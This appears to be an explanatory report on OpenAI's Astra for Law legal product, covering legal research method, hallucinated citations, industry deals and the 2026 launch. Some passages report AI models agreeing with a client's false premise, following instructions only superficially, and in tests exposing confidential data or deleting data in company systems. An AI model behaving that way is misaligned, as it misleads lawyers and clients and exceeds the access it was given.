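# Astra for Law: OpenAI's first dedicated legal product

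## How lawyers research, draft and check, and where AI systems fit

Astra for Law is a configuration of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose AI model, for legal research and drafting. The underlying model is the same, but OpenAI added a searchable collection of US legal materials, instructions for legal analysis and writing, and settings for law firms. OpenAI launched it on 17 September 2026, initially for selected law firms, and *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) reported the launch the same day. Lawyers researched and drafted long before such software existed, using a routine that US law schools teach in the first year.

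### From a client's facts to a supported answer

The average lawyer spends much of her working time on research, according to *Sources of American Law*, a textbook for first-year students (Steenken and Brooks, 2023). US law is too large for anyone to memorise, and it keeps changing. A small hypothetical question from *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) shows the routine: a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal.

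The lawyer starts with the facts. CALI's *The Research Process*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the same textbook, lists what to settle before any search: who the parties are and how they are related, what information is missing, which jurisdiction's law applies, which court would hear the dispute, and the exact question. Here the opponent is a federal agency, which decides the answer even though the client may not think it worth stressing.

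Lawyers then search for authorities, the sources of law they can cite. Constitutions rank highest, followed by statutes, judicial opinions and the regulations that government agencies issue. Treatises and law-review articles explain the law and may persuade a judge, but no court has to follow them. Researchers still often begin with a treatise because it supplies search terms. A lawyer defending against a copyright claim will get too many results for "copyright" and may do better with "fair use", a common defence. CALI advises starting with a narrow search and widening it later, though a beginner who looks only for cases with nearly identical facts may find none.

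The Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure set the appeal deadline. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) allows 30 days for an ordinary civil appeal, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party. In such a case, a reader who stopped at the first provision would have a real, relevant source but the wrong deadline. A client who was told "30 days" on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still open.

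The text of a rule leaves many questions open. Legislators write in general terms, courts decide what the words mean for particular facts, and later courts follow those readings as precedent. Suppose the client had sued a private contractor that runs a clinic for the department. Whether the longer deadline applied would depend on how judges had read the rule, so the lawyer would have to read their opinions. CALI's *Judicial Opinions & Common Law* explains that this is slower than reading statutes because opinions are long, publishers print them by date rather than by subject, and a single case can contain several. The majority opinion carries the most weight. A judge who disagrees with the result may write a dissent, and one who accepts the result but not the reasoning may write a concurrence. A lawyer may cite either to persuade a court, but neither is binding.

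The lawyer looks in the majority opinion for the holding, which is what the court decided. A statement is part of the holding if the court actually decided the point, did so on the facts before it, and relied on the point to reach its judgment. The rest is dicta, remarks that do not bind later courts. For example, if an appeal court dismisses an appeal filed on day 45 because the contractor is not an agency, the dismissal and the reason for it are the holding. If the court adds that the answer might differ for a company that the government owns outright, that remark is dicta, and a brief that cites it as settled law is wrong even though the remark appears in the opinion. The line can be hard to draw, as Criminal Legal News points out, because judges mix hypotheticals and commentary into their reasoning, and even eminent judges have misplaced it.

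An opinion with a helpful holding may not be one the court has to follow. A precedent is binding only if it applies the same jurisdiction's law and comes from a higher court in the direct line of appeal. Steenken and Brooks give the example of a federal trial in eastern Kentucky, where the judge must follow the opinions of the US Supreme Court and of the Sixth Circuit, the appeal court for that region. The judge may find an opinion from another regional appeal court persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. If the dispute is about negligence under Kentucky law, however, the judge must follow the Kentucky Supreme Court.

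The lawyer also has to check that each authority is still good law. A court may have overruled the decision, as the Supreme Court overruled *Plessy v. Ferguson* in *Brown v. Board of Education*, or a legislature may have replaced the rule by statute. Later courts may also have "distinguished" the case, meaning they accepted its rule but declined to apply it to different facts, which narrows its reach a little each time. Lawyers look this up in a citator, a database that lists the later sources citing a given one. Lexis has Shepard's, Westlaw has KeyCite and Bloomberg Law has BCite, all with coloured symbols that work roughly like traffic lights. The publishers' editors use their judgement in assigning the symbols, so the same case can be red on one service and yellow on another. A case can also be marked red because of one issue and still be good law on a different one. For these reasons,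 Steenken and Brooks tell students to read the later decisions themselves.

The researcher then applies the authorities to the client's facts and writes the answer, including its limits. In the example, a sound answer would be that the client has 60 days because a federal agency was a party, but the researcher would still need to check when the court entered its judgment and whether any later motion moved the starting date. Researchers often have to return to searching while they draft. CALI describes researchers who discover, halfway through writing, that their authorities do not support what they have just written, or that a fact they had passed over was crucial in the opinions. They cannot be certain when to stop, but it is a good sign if they keep finding the same authorities.

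### Reviewing a deal

Much of the work at large law firms does not involve courts. When one company buys another, the seller puts its contracts, leases, licences and employment records into a data room, a secure online store that the buyer's lawyers can access. The lawyers carry out due diligence by reading these files for anything that should change the price, the terms or the decision to buy. A typical example is a clause that lets a major customer cancel if the company changes hands. One such clause among a thousand contracts can matter more than everything else in the data room, so a reviewer who finds nearly all of these clauses may still have missed the most important one.

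The two sides then negotiate the wording. Many firms and clients keep a playbook, a written guide to what they will accept, refuse or propose. Following a playbook, a lawyer might accept a cap on a supplier's liability at twelve months' fees, but refuse a lower one and offer the playbook's wording instead. The lawyer checks each clause of the draft against the playbook and enters redlines, which are tracked edits that the other side can accept, reject or rewrite. The lawyer responsible for the work, often a partner, reads the marked-up draft and approves it before it leaves the firm.

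Software companies have targeted the middle steps of this sequence. *AI and the legal profession*, an analysis by Kozaris, Campbell and Kumaragamage for the Australian law firm Allens, lists reviewing contracts against a playbook, spotting deviations and drafting redlines among the functions of a legal add-on that Anthropic released in February 2026. Whether to concede a point for a valued customer is a commercial decision, and the client expects a named lawyer to answer for the advice.

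### Answering from memory and answering from search

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. On its own, it answers legal questions from patterns it retained from training, without looking anything up. Because that training stopped on a certain date, the model may treat a decision that a court overruled last month as good law.

Invented cases arise in the same way. US citations have a rigid form: "721 F.Supp. 906" means page 906 of volume 721 of the Federal Supplement, a series that prints decisions of federal trial courts. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* explains that a model drafting a brief produces a citation where one would normally appear. The series may be real, the volume number plausible and the formatting correct, even though no court ever decided the case. Such errors are usually called hallucinations,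 and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving them.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software turns the lawyer's question into queries, searches a collection of documents, and gives the model the question along with the passages that match best in wording or meaning. The model writes its answer from those passages and can attach a link to each statement. *Legal Generative AI*, a university textbook chapter from the CAUL OER Collective, describes RAG as one way to adapt a general model to law, alongside fine-tuning, which means training the model further on legal tasks. With RAG, the collection can include last week's decisions, and the lawyer can open the sources to check the answer.

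Errors can still start in the search, in the writing or in the interaction of the two, according to Taranukhin and Shwartz's *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026). In the appeal deadline example, the search may return the 30-day paragraph and miss the 60-day one. Or it may return both, and the model may still answer "yes, 30 days" because the client's question suggested that figure. Taranukhin and Shwartz call this false-premise compliance, one of eight kinds of failure on their list. Others correspond closely to the steps of the research routine: a dissent presented as controlling law, a rule from the wrong jurisdiction, a rule that has since changed, a real source that does not support the claim. They tested their scoring method on 18 answers they had written by hand, not on any commercial product, so the list shows what to look for but not how often each failure happens.

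*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) argues that invented authorities and misattributed support are separate verification problems. A database lookup will usually expose a case that does not exist, but to catch a real case cited for the wrong point, somebody has to read the passage and compare it with the claim. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five AI models on this checking and found that all of them struggled with the subtler errors. Sometimes the obstacle is access to data rather than ability. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong page references because free public databases often leave out the official page numbers. A legal AI product's ability to check citations therefore depends partly on which databases it can access.

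The good-law check can fail too. In Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, a lawyer describes an AI tool that wrongly reported that the Supreme Court had agreed to review a key case. The Court had declined, and the lawyer noticed the error only some days later. A system that refuses every doubtful question would avoid such mistakes, but it would also withhold procedural information that the law plainly supports. Taranukhin and Shwartz would rather have the system give the part of the answer that the authority supports, state the condition, and ask for the missing fact, as a careful lawyer does.

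### Matters, APIs, plugins and agents

Law firms organise their work by matter, which is one piece of work for one client, with its own file, team and access rules. Because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, an AI system inside a firm cannot simply search everything the firm has stored.

Lawyers can use AI models in several ways. One is through an API, which lets another company's software call an OpenAI model. A lawyer might type into a start-up's contract tool, which sends the text to OpenAI and displays the reply, perhaps without showing OpenAI's name. With a plugin, the lawyer works in ChatGPT, which can then read from or act in another program, such as the firm's document system. Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers a plugin that connects ChatGPT Enterprise to CourtListener, its database of court opinions and filings. *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (O'Diah,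 2026) describes a similar connector that Anthropic's model Claude can use to search case law, write a research memo or verify citations.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and with limited human intervention. A chatbot might summarise one opinion. Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026) gives an example of a larger task, which is to find and summarise every "circuit split" on a doctrine, meaning every point on which the federal appeal courts disagree. That takes many searches and a lot of reading, and an early mistake can undermine all the later work. *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report by the trade site Artificial Lawyer, suggested that the model was already very useful under an experienced lawyer's supervision, and asked when that supervision would shrink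 to "a quick once-over".

### Who sells software to law firms

Legal research publishers own the big collections of cases and commentary. Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw and an AI tool, CoCounsel, and LexisNexis sells Lexis+. Makers of document systems, such as iManage and NetDocuments, store a firm's files by matter and control who can open them. E-discovery firms, such as Relativity and Nuix, help lawyers sort the many emails and records that the parties to a lawsuit must hand over. Legal AI start-ups, such as Harvey and Legora, sell tools for research, drafting and contract review that are built on other companies' models.

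Kozaris and colleagues see an advantage for specialist legal AI companies in building on other companies' models, since they can pick the most suitable model for each task, while a model maker sells its own. But this also makes the specialists dependent on model makers. Harvey and CoCounsel both ran on OpenAI models when CAUL OER Collective described them in 2025, and LexisNexis used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A model maker that starts selling to law firms therefore competes with its own customers.

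Many law firms charge by the hour, so a tool that halves the time for a task also halves the fee, unless the firm changes its prices or fills the hours with other work. Firms therefore have the most reason to want software for work that clients resist paying for, such as the invoice items Fortune (2025) called busywork, and for fixed-fee work, where saving time doesn't reduce the fee.

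## OpenAI's path from model supplier to legal products, 2022 to August 2026

OpenAI first reached lawyers through other companies' software. In 2022 Winston Weinberg, a first-year associate at the law firm O'Melveny & Myers, and Gabriel Pereyra, an AI researcher who had worked at DeepMind and Meta, used GPT-3, a publicly available OpenAI language model, to answer landlord and tenant questions from Reddit. They showed the results to attorneys, who said they would have sent the answers to 86 of 100 questions to a client unedited. Weinberg gave that figure in *Harvey*, an OpenAI customer story about the company the two men later founded.

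Harvey's founders emailed their chatbot to OpenAI and to its general counsel, because they expected a lawyer to see how good the answers were. Fortune (2025) reported that they met OpenAI's executives on 4 July 2022 and that the OpenAI Startup Fund soon invested. Harvey's careers page dates this first round to August. The round became public in November, when Ambrogi's *Stealth Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises $5M in Round Led By OpenAI* described a company that would let lawyers draft and research by typing plain instructions. The fund also joined Harvey's $21 million round in 2023, according to Legal IT Insider's *Investment*, and a December round that valued the company at $715 million, according to Wachtell Lipton's *Harvey in its Series B financing*. The fund therefore owned part of Harvey while OpenAI sold the company models.

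### A custom model for case law

Harvey wanted to let lawyers paste in a client's question and get a thorough answer that cited all its sources. It first tried fine-tuning OpenAI's models through the API, and then tried retrieval-augmented generation. Weinberg found that retrieval could answer very simple questions about an area of law the lawyer didn't know well, but that was little use to most attorneys. He said litigators read case law to find "ammo" for an argument, which is much harder to find.

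Harvey and OpenAI then trained a custom model. Harvey's lawyers explained how case-law research works, and OpenAI's researchers explained which parts of the training they could change. They began with case law from Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, and later added case law from the rest of the country. The additions came to the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text that each represent about three-quarters of an English word on average.

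Harvey tested the model with attorneys at ten of the largest law firms, who compared its answers side by side with GPT-4's answers to the same questions and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. OpenAI also reported an 83% increase in factual responses. Weinberg said the lawyers usually chose the custom model's answer because it was longer and more complete. That makes the 97% weaker evidence than it looks, since a lawyer can prefer a longer answer without having checked its citations. Weinberg also said that the model did not make up cases and that the cited case supported every sentence, but OpenAI published no count of errors.

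Harvey dropped the custom model after newer general models outperformed it, according to Sacra's *Harvey workflow-first legal AI*, and now uses different models and tools for different steps of a task. Fortune's *Harvey raises $300 million at $5 billion valuation* (2025) noted that by June 2025 Harvey was using Anthropic's Claude as well as OpenAI's models. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion about custom training, since Astra for Law runs on its general model.

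### Ironclad's contract tools

Ironclad sells software that companies use to draft, negotiate and track contracts. Ironclad recalled that one of its employees came across GPT-3 in mid-2022 and realised it could write convincing contract language. Cai GoGwilt, a co-founder, was more impressed by how well OpenAI's models followed instructions. They could change a few words of a clause and leave the rest alone, which matters in a negotiation because the other side will read every change.

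In February 2023 Ironclad released AI Assist, which ran on GPT-3. It compared a contract with the customer's playbook and entered redlines in Microsoft Word. Users could also highlight a passage and ask for several alternative wordings, according to LawNext's *Contracts Company Ironclad Taps Into GPT-3 for Instant Document Redlining* (2023). In April Ironclad moved the tool to GPT-4. LawNext's *Ironclad’s AI Contract Redlining Tool AI Assist Comes Out of Beta* (2023) noted that the start-up Casetext had already built its CoCounsel assistant on GPT-4 and that CoCounsel could also suggest redlines.

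Jason Boehmig, then Ironclad's chief executive, said in OpenAI's *Ironclad* that a first pass at redlining usually took about 40 minutes and that users of AI Assist were finishing in two minutes. He was promoting his own product, and he did not say how many problems the faster pass missed. In an interview for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Assisting Knowledge Workers*, he said that OpenAI's technology had brought his product plans forward by three to five years and that OpenAI was also an Ironclad customer.

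### What a supplier earns, and what it doesn't see

OpenAI charges API customers for the tokens they send and the tokens the model generates. Suppose an in-house lawyer runs a 12,000-word supply agreement through a tool like AI Assist. The agreement is about 16,000 tokens, and the software also sends the relevant parts of the playbook. The software company pays OpenAI for all of that text and for the redlines the model returns, regardless of how much the agreement is worth. The lawyer's employer pays the software company a price that OpenAI doesn't set.

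The software company also keeps the customer relationship. Its staff train the lawyers, hear their complaints and decide which model to use, and they can switch from OpenAI's model to a rival's without the lawyers noticing. OpenAI learns little from the traffic because, by default, it does not train its models on text sent through the API.

In return, a supplier can sell to competitors at the same time. LexisNexis agreed in February 2025 to use OpenAI's APIs across its products and to work with OpenAI on fine-tuning, Artificial Lawyer reported. Its main competitor, Thomson Reuters, bought custom OpenAI models for CoCounsel, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders*. Paying by the token can also reduce the profits of software companies that charge a flat fee per lawyer, because their costs rise with every extra document while their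 income stays the same. In June 2026, Artificial Lawyer wrote of legal AI's "growing token price problem".

Some lawyers had meanwhile begun to use OpenAI's own products. In June 2025 the investor and former lawyer Zack Abramowitz wrote that more and more attorneys were telling him they preferred Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes a report, even where their firms had not approved it. beSpacific's *Harvey, OpenAI, and the race to use AI to revolutionize Big Law* included his remark alongside critics' warnings that OpenAI could build its own legal model and outcompete Harvey. Both were weak evidence, because Abramowitz was relaying conversations and the critics were speculating about a plan OpenAI had not announced.

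### The DocuGPT scare, autumn 2025

On 29 September 2025 OpenAI began publishing a series about how it used its own technology. The opening post, *Building OpenAI with OpenAI* (Lionetti, 2025), listed five internal tools, including DocuGPT, an agent that turns contracts into searchable data.

A companion post by OpenAI (2025) explained why the company had built the agent. In less than six months, the customer contracts its finance team had to review had grown from hundreds a month to more than a thousand, while the team had hired one new person. Staff had been reading each contract line by line and typing its start date, billing terms and renewal clauses into a spreadsheet. The agent takes in PDFs, scans and phone photos with handwritten edits, pulls out the relevant passages and fills in a table. It also flags non-standard terms, with reasons and a reference. The finance staff check the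 results the next morning. OpenAI said this had halved review time.

DocuGPT did accounting work on contracts that both sides had already signed, including helping to classify revenue under ASC 606, a US accounting standard. OpenAI stated that it used the tool "only at OpenAI", but software companies and their investors were still alarmed. Artificial Lawyer's *OpenAI Shows Off Contract Review Agent* (2025), published on 6 October, called it an internal experiment that could make legal tech companies a little nervous, and noted that OpenAI was happy to talk to companies with similar needs.

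Shares in DocuSign, which makes software for signing and managing contracts, fell more than 10% as headlines about DocuGPT appeared, according to Business Insider's *Inside the battle in legal tech to 'OpenAI-proof' its business*. The article also reported that start-ups were choosing narrow specialities in the hope that a general chatbot could not replace them, and that OpenAI, as Harvey's first investor, had a stake in the success of legal software. As of October 2025, investors feared a direct move into law by OpenAI, but the company had not announced one.

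### The share falls of February 2026

Anthropic released a legal product before OpenAI did. On Friday 30 January 2026, it announced 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its office-work agent, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. One was for legal work, mainly contract review and other routine tasks in company legal departments. Several accounts date the announcement to February, when the markets reacted.

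On Tuesday 3 February, shares in the owners of the big legal databases fell sharply. RELX, which owns LexisNexis, lost more than 14% and the Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer more than 12%, according to Reuters' *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026). Thomson Reuters, the news agency's parent company, fell a record 16%. Some reports give other figures because prices moved so much during the day. Indyk and Masoni reported for Reuters that RELX was at one point down as much as 17% and heading for its biggest drop since 1988. On Wednesday the selling spread to Asia, where the Japanese software companies NEC, Nomura Research and Fujitsu fell 8% to 11%, Reuters reported. CNN (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters rose more than 1% that day and RELX fell a further 1.5%.

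Traders and analysts quoted in Reuters' *AI concerns pummel European software stocks* (2026) called the plugin one of several catalysts for the sell-off. Investors had already been selling software shares for days. Shares in the German software company SAP had dropped more than 16% the previous week after a disappointing forecast, and RELX shares had been sliding for a year.

Analysts also disagreed about what Anthropic's tool threatened. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* said the plugin had nothing to do with legal research, the core of the legal business at Thomson Reuters and RELX, and called all three companies' shares significantly undervalued. Marchese (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, saw a threat to Thomson Reuters' software for reviewing contracts and managing routine work,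 which the company was counting on for growth.

The falls are hard to explain by the threat to legal business alone. According to Morningstar, legal work brought in 45% of operating profit at Thomson Reuters, but only 10% to 13% at RELX and Wolters Kluwer. If every pound of profit counts equally towards a share price, RELX lost slightly more value in one day than its legal business was worth. Investors must have been marking down its other data businesses too, or the market as a whole. No publisher had reported losing customers to the plugin. Toby Ogg, an analyst at JP Morgan, said the software sector was "being sentenced before trial".

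In early 2026 OpenAI was still working through partners. It joined with Eudia, a legal AI start-up, to support legal and procurement teams in the US Department of War and other agencies, according to a later Global Legal Post article, *OpenAI hires Ironclad co-founder as tech giant moves into legaltech*.

### May 2026: engineers for hire and a leaked plan

On 11 May OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, a business that sends engineers to work inside customers' organisations. OpenAI controls the company and owns a majority of it. Nineteen investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators joined as partners, led by the private equity firm TPG, and the company started with more than $4 billion. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 specialists in this work, but regulators had yet to approve the purchase.

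These forward-deployed engineers first look for the places where AI would be most valuable to the customer. They choose a few processes with the customer's managers, then build and test systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and software. This lets OpenAI see a customer's work closely, which it can't do when it sells through an API. The announcement did not mention law. The nearest link was that the law firm Cooley had advised OpenAI on forming the company, according to Cooley's *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026). Cooley was later among the first firms to build tools with Astra for Law.

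A week later, on 18 May, Artificial Lawyer's *OpenAI Plans ‘Codex For Legal’* (2026) was the first report of a dedicated legal product. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which the company had been extending to other computer work. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI was planning versions for several kinds of business, including law, and might call the legal version "Codex for Legal". They also said that OpenAI had approached an executive from a well-known contracts company and was considering several more senior hires.

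The article presented the rest as conjecture. The product could be a set of plugins, like Anthropic's. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how it would fit with ChatGPT, or whether lawyers could use it without an engineer's help. The sources were right about the hire, but OpenAI did not keep the name.

OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, wrote on X that same week that "The model alone is no longer the product". He was describing OpenAI's business as a whole. Artificial Lawyer's *OpenAI Announcement, Law School Crushes AI Use, Legal Innovators +* (2026) said it had no idea when the legal product would arrive.

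### June 2026: Boehmig joins OpenAI

On 1 June Jason Boehmig announced on LinkedIn that he had started work at OpenAI, leading its products for the legal industry. Twelve years earlier he had left his job as a law firm associate to start Ironclad. LawNext's *Ironclad Founder Jason Boehmig Joins OpenAI to Develop Products* (2026) put the value that Ironclad had reached under him at $3.2 billion. He had stepped down as chief executive in 2025 but was still executive chairman and a board member of the company, which had built its contract tools on OpenAI's models and sold them to legal departments.

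Boehmig's LinkedIn profile gave his aim as "Building AGI for law", according to Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Hires Ironclad Co-Founder Jason Boehmig as Tech Giant Moves Into Legaltech*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work, so the term is an odd fit for a single profession. The slogan also doesn't define what would count as achieving it. Harvey had already told job applicants that it was "building legal AGI".

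The post itself was more conciliatory. Boehmig asked to hear from people building legal software and wrote that it would be a mistake to think any one company could do it alone, "even a frontier lab" (a developer of the most advanced models). He gave no product name, price or date. Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* was less reassuring for those builders, warning that the line between model suppliers and application makers could blur.

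OpenAI confirmed its move into law to the news site Law.com, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI enters legal AI market, hiring Ironclad co-founder Jason Boehmig* (2026). On 2 June it released Codex plugins for work including banking, sales and stock-market investing, and said that features for law and corporate finance would follow soon, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plans AI Tools for Finance, Legal in Race With Anthropic* (2026) reported. It was still unclear what form the legal product would take and how much effort OpenAI would put into it. Artificial Lawyer that day outlined outcomes ranging from OpenAI taking over routine contract work to gradually losing interest, and said it was "really hard to say" which was more likely.

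Some law firms were already buying OpenAI's general products directly before any legal edition existed. On 1 September OpenAI (2026) published a customer story about Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian firm that used ChatGPT and Codex. Of the staff with access to ChatGPT, 87% were active users, more than twice the rate the firm typically saw for other tools. Selected checks for conflicts of interest and money laundering that had taken three to eight hours now took five minutes, and one recruitment research task went from about four hours to 20 minutes.

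## What OpenAI launched on 17 September 2026

Sixteen days after publishing the Gilbert + Tobin story, OpenAI launched Astra for Law, a product for lawyers. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) described it as a "foundation" on which law firms and legal technology companies could build their own tools. It is GPT-6 Astra with a legal search index, instructions and law-firm settings added, rather than a new model, as Riley pointed out.

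Training changes the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds to text. OpenAI trained a custom model on case law for Harvey. For Astra for Law, it left GPT-6 Astra's numbers unchanged and gives the model instructions and opinions from the index along with the lawyer's question. OpenAI can therefore update the product by adding new opinions to the index, and when it has a better general model, it can use that model with the same index and instructions. However, Astra for Law also has any weaknesses that GPT-6 Astra has. For example, the model may fail to treat a dissent as a dissent even when instructed to.

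### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of users on 3 September 2026, two weeks before the legal launch. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a post for business customers from the following week, called it the company's most capable model and claimed leading results in professional work, web browsing, software engineering and science. The model can also operate ordinary computer applications through their screens, including those without an API, which could matter at law firms that still keep some records in old software. OpenAI's developer reference page, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the tools the model can call, including web search, search through a customer's files, and code execution.

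OpenAI's launch post describes two changes that bear on legal research. The first is in how GPT-6 Astra handles missing information. If the user doesn't answer a question, the model makes reasonable assumptions where appropriate and continues, but it waits for a reply before important decisions. A lawyer would want this, provided the model correctly identifies which facts are important. In the example of the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs, the deadline doubled because of who the opponent was, so a model that assumed a private opponent would have given the wrong date.

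The second change affects how the model handles messages sent during a long task. Earlier models sometimes treated such a message as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its limits. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra adds the new requirement and keeps the old ones. A lawyer who asks for Texas cases only, and an hour later asks for a paragraph on damages, should therefore get a paragraph on damages that uses only Texas cases. The same post quotes a customer who saw a big improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially on complex legal tasks. The quote is weak evidence because OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

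OpenAI also tested the model for mistakes it might make when given access to a company's systems, such as exposing confidential information, sharing a dashboard too widely and deleting data. OpenAI reported 89% fewer such mistakes for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 75% fewer than for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These figures are relative, so a law firm would also need to know how often the mistakes still happened. GPT-6 Astra was also the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it had strengthened its protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model.

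### The legal search index

Astra for Law consults the legal search index, a collection of US legal materials, instead of relying on general web search. GPT-6 Astra can already search the web, but the results mix court opinions with news stories, law firm blogs and forum posts. The index covers case law, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions, which are rulings by government agencies on particular disputes or applications. According to Riley, it spans more than 230 million web addresses, and OpenAI adds sources daily.

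The range of materials matters because a legal answer often depends on several kinds of source. A lawyer advising an employer may need a statute, the regulation that fills in its details, and the decisions of the agency that enforces both. A database of court opinions would contain only the parts of these that judges had quoted.

The figure of 230 million web addresses is harder to interpret, because a long statute may take up hundreds of them, one for each section, and the same opinion may appear at several. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) says that Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, offers a service that checks citations against a database of more than 18 million. Even if each of those citations led to a separate page, they would account for only about 8% of the index. The rest would have to be statutes, regulations, agency rulings,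 opinions without a printed citation, or duplicates.

CourtListener supplies the index's case law. OpenAI put its coverage at over 99.9% of published US precedential decisions, a figure that Free Law Project's own announcement that day did not repeat. The figure does not cover the many decisions that US appeal courts label unpublished, which do not bind later courts, although lawyers may still cite recent federal ones. It also does not cover the many trial court orders that never appear in the printed reports. A litigator who wants to know how a particular judge has handled similar motions may care more about those orders than about the leading precedents. A search may still miss a decision that is in the index, although in OpenAI's launch test Astra for Law answered more research questions correctly than GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search.

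CourtListener also became available in ChatGPT through a plugin on the same day, which Dahlberg (2026) announced in *Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT*. The plugin gives ChatGPT access to Free Law Project's whole research platform, including opinions, transcripts of oral arguments, records of which cases cite which, and court filings collected from PACER, the federal courts' online records system. Riley did not list filings among the index's materials, so a lawyer who wants to read the brief that won a similar case would use the plugin. It can also set alerts, so that a team following dozens of lawsuits learns when one of them cites a particular decision.

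OpenAI does not have exclusive access to this material. O'Diah announced the equivalent connector for Claude on 12 May, and Free Law Project (2026) announced one for Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal on 25 August. These connectors all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside data, so other AI assistants can connect in the same way. The case law therefore gives OpenAI little advantage over its rivals. Any advantage must come from the rest of the index, the quality of the search, or the model.

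### What the index leaves out

The index contains no law from other countries. A London firm could use it for the American side of a deal, but would need another source for the English law. A week after the launch, Taylor (2026) reported in *OpenAI introduces law-specific AI tool, Astra for Law* that the product was also available only in the United States, though OpenAI expected to offer it in more countries soon.

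The index also lacks the commentary, such as treatises and practice guides, that legal publishers license to their subscribers. A good treatise chapter on fair use saves a researcher a great deal of time by sorting hundreds of copyright decisions into groups, explaining where the courts disagree and identifying which opinions judges follow. Without one, a model has to work this out from the opinions it retrieves, and it may miss a line of cases that uses different words for the same idea.

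The most serious gap is the lack of a citator like Shepard's or KeyCite. CourtListener lists which cases cite which, but the list doesn't show whether a court followed or rejected a precedent. Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it against examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare. The citator was still unfinished on 17 November 2026, when Hicks advised readers to use a commercial one to find cases that courts have overturned or set aside.

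Astra for Law can partly make up for this by searching for later decisions and reading them. That may work well when a higher court has explicitly overruled an earlier case. It is harder when a court rejects the reasoning without naming the case, or when several courts have each narrowed it slightly. A firm that uses Astra for Law to prepare court filings therefore still needs a subscription to one of the research services.

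### What the instructions ask of the model

GPT-6 Astra follows OpenAI's instructions when it works as Astra for Law. Taylor summarised their purpose as analysing the client's facts, developing arguments and identifying strong counterarguments. Three of the more specific instructions address problems that a supervising lawyer would correct in a junior's draft.

One is to separate a court's holding from its other remarks. A model may use a helpful sentence from an opinion because it is real and on the right subject, but the sentence may not be part of the holding. A search system that passes along only a few paragraphs may not include enough of the case to show whether it is.

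Another instruction is to address the cases that go against the client. Lawyers need to do this because the other side will find those cases, and because ethics rules in the United States require them to tell the court about directly contrary binding authority that the opponent has failed to mention. A model could follow the instruction only superficially by adding a paragraph of weak counterarguments, and the lawyer would have to know the field to notice.

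The third instruction applies to contracts, where the model should show how an exception shifts risk between the parties. In an invented example, a supplier of payroll software charges $1 million a year and caps its liability at one year's fees. If a data leak costs the customer $6 million, the customer can recover $1 million and bears the other $5 million. But if the customer's lawyers add "except for breaches of confidentiality" to the cap, and the leak counts as such a breach, the supplier owes the full $6 million. A summary that reported a $1 million liability cap with an exception for confidentiality would be accurate but not much use. The model should explain that the cap no longer applies to a data leak, which is the most likely large loss for a company that handles other people's payroll records.

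### An invented question, worked through

This example uses real law, but the client and the sequence of searches are invented. On 1 March a supplier in Georgia sues a distributor in Tennessee in a Georgia state court and emails the distributor a copy of the complaint. On 20 March a process server formally delivers the complaint with a summons. The distributor wants to move the case to federal court, a step called removal that federal law allows in some cases. On 10 April its lawyer asks Astra for Law whether it is too late to remove the case.

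The model first turns the question into searches of the index, such as "deadline for removal" and "complaint received before service". One result is the federal statute, which gives a defendant 30 days after receiving the complaint "through service or otherwise". Read alone, those words mean the 30 days began with the email of 1 March and ended on 31 March.

The searches also return passages from two opinions in the same lawsuit. In 1999 the Supreme Court held in *Murphy Brothers v. Michetti Pipe Stringing* that the 30 days do not start when a defendant merely receives the complaint without any formal service. Three justices dissented and would have applied the statute's words as written. The Court reversed a 1997 ruling by the federal appeal court for the region that includes Georgia, which had held that a faxed copy of the complaint started the 30 days. Federal judges in Georgia must follow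 that appeal court, so the passage from its opinion looks decisive to a reader who doesn't know it was reversed.

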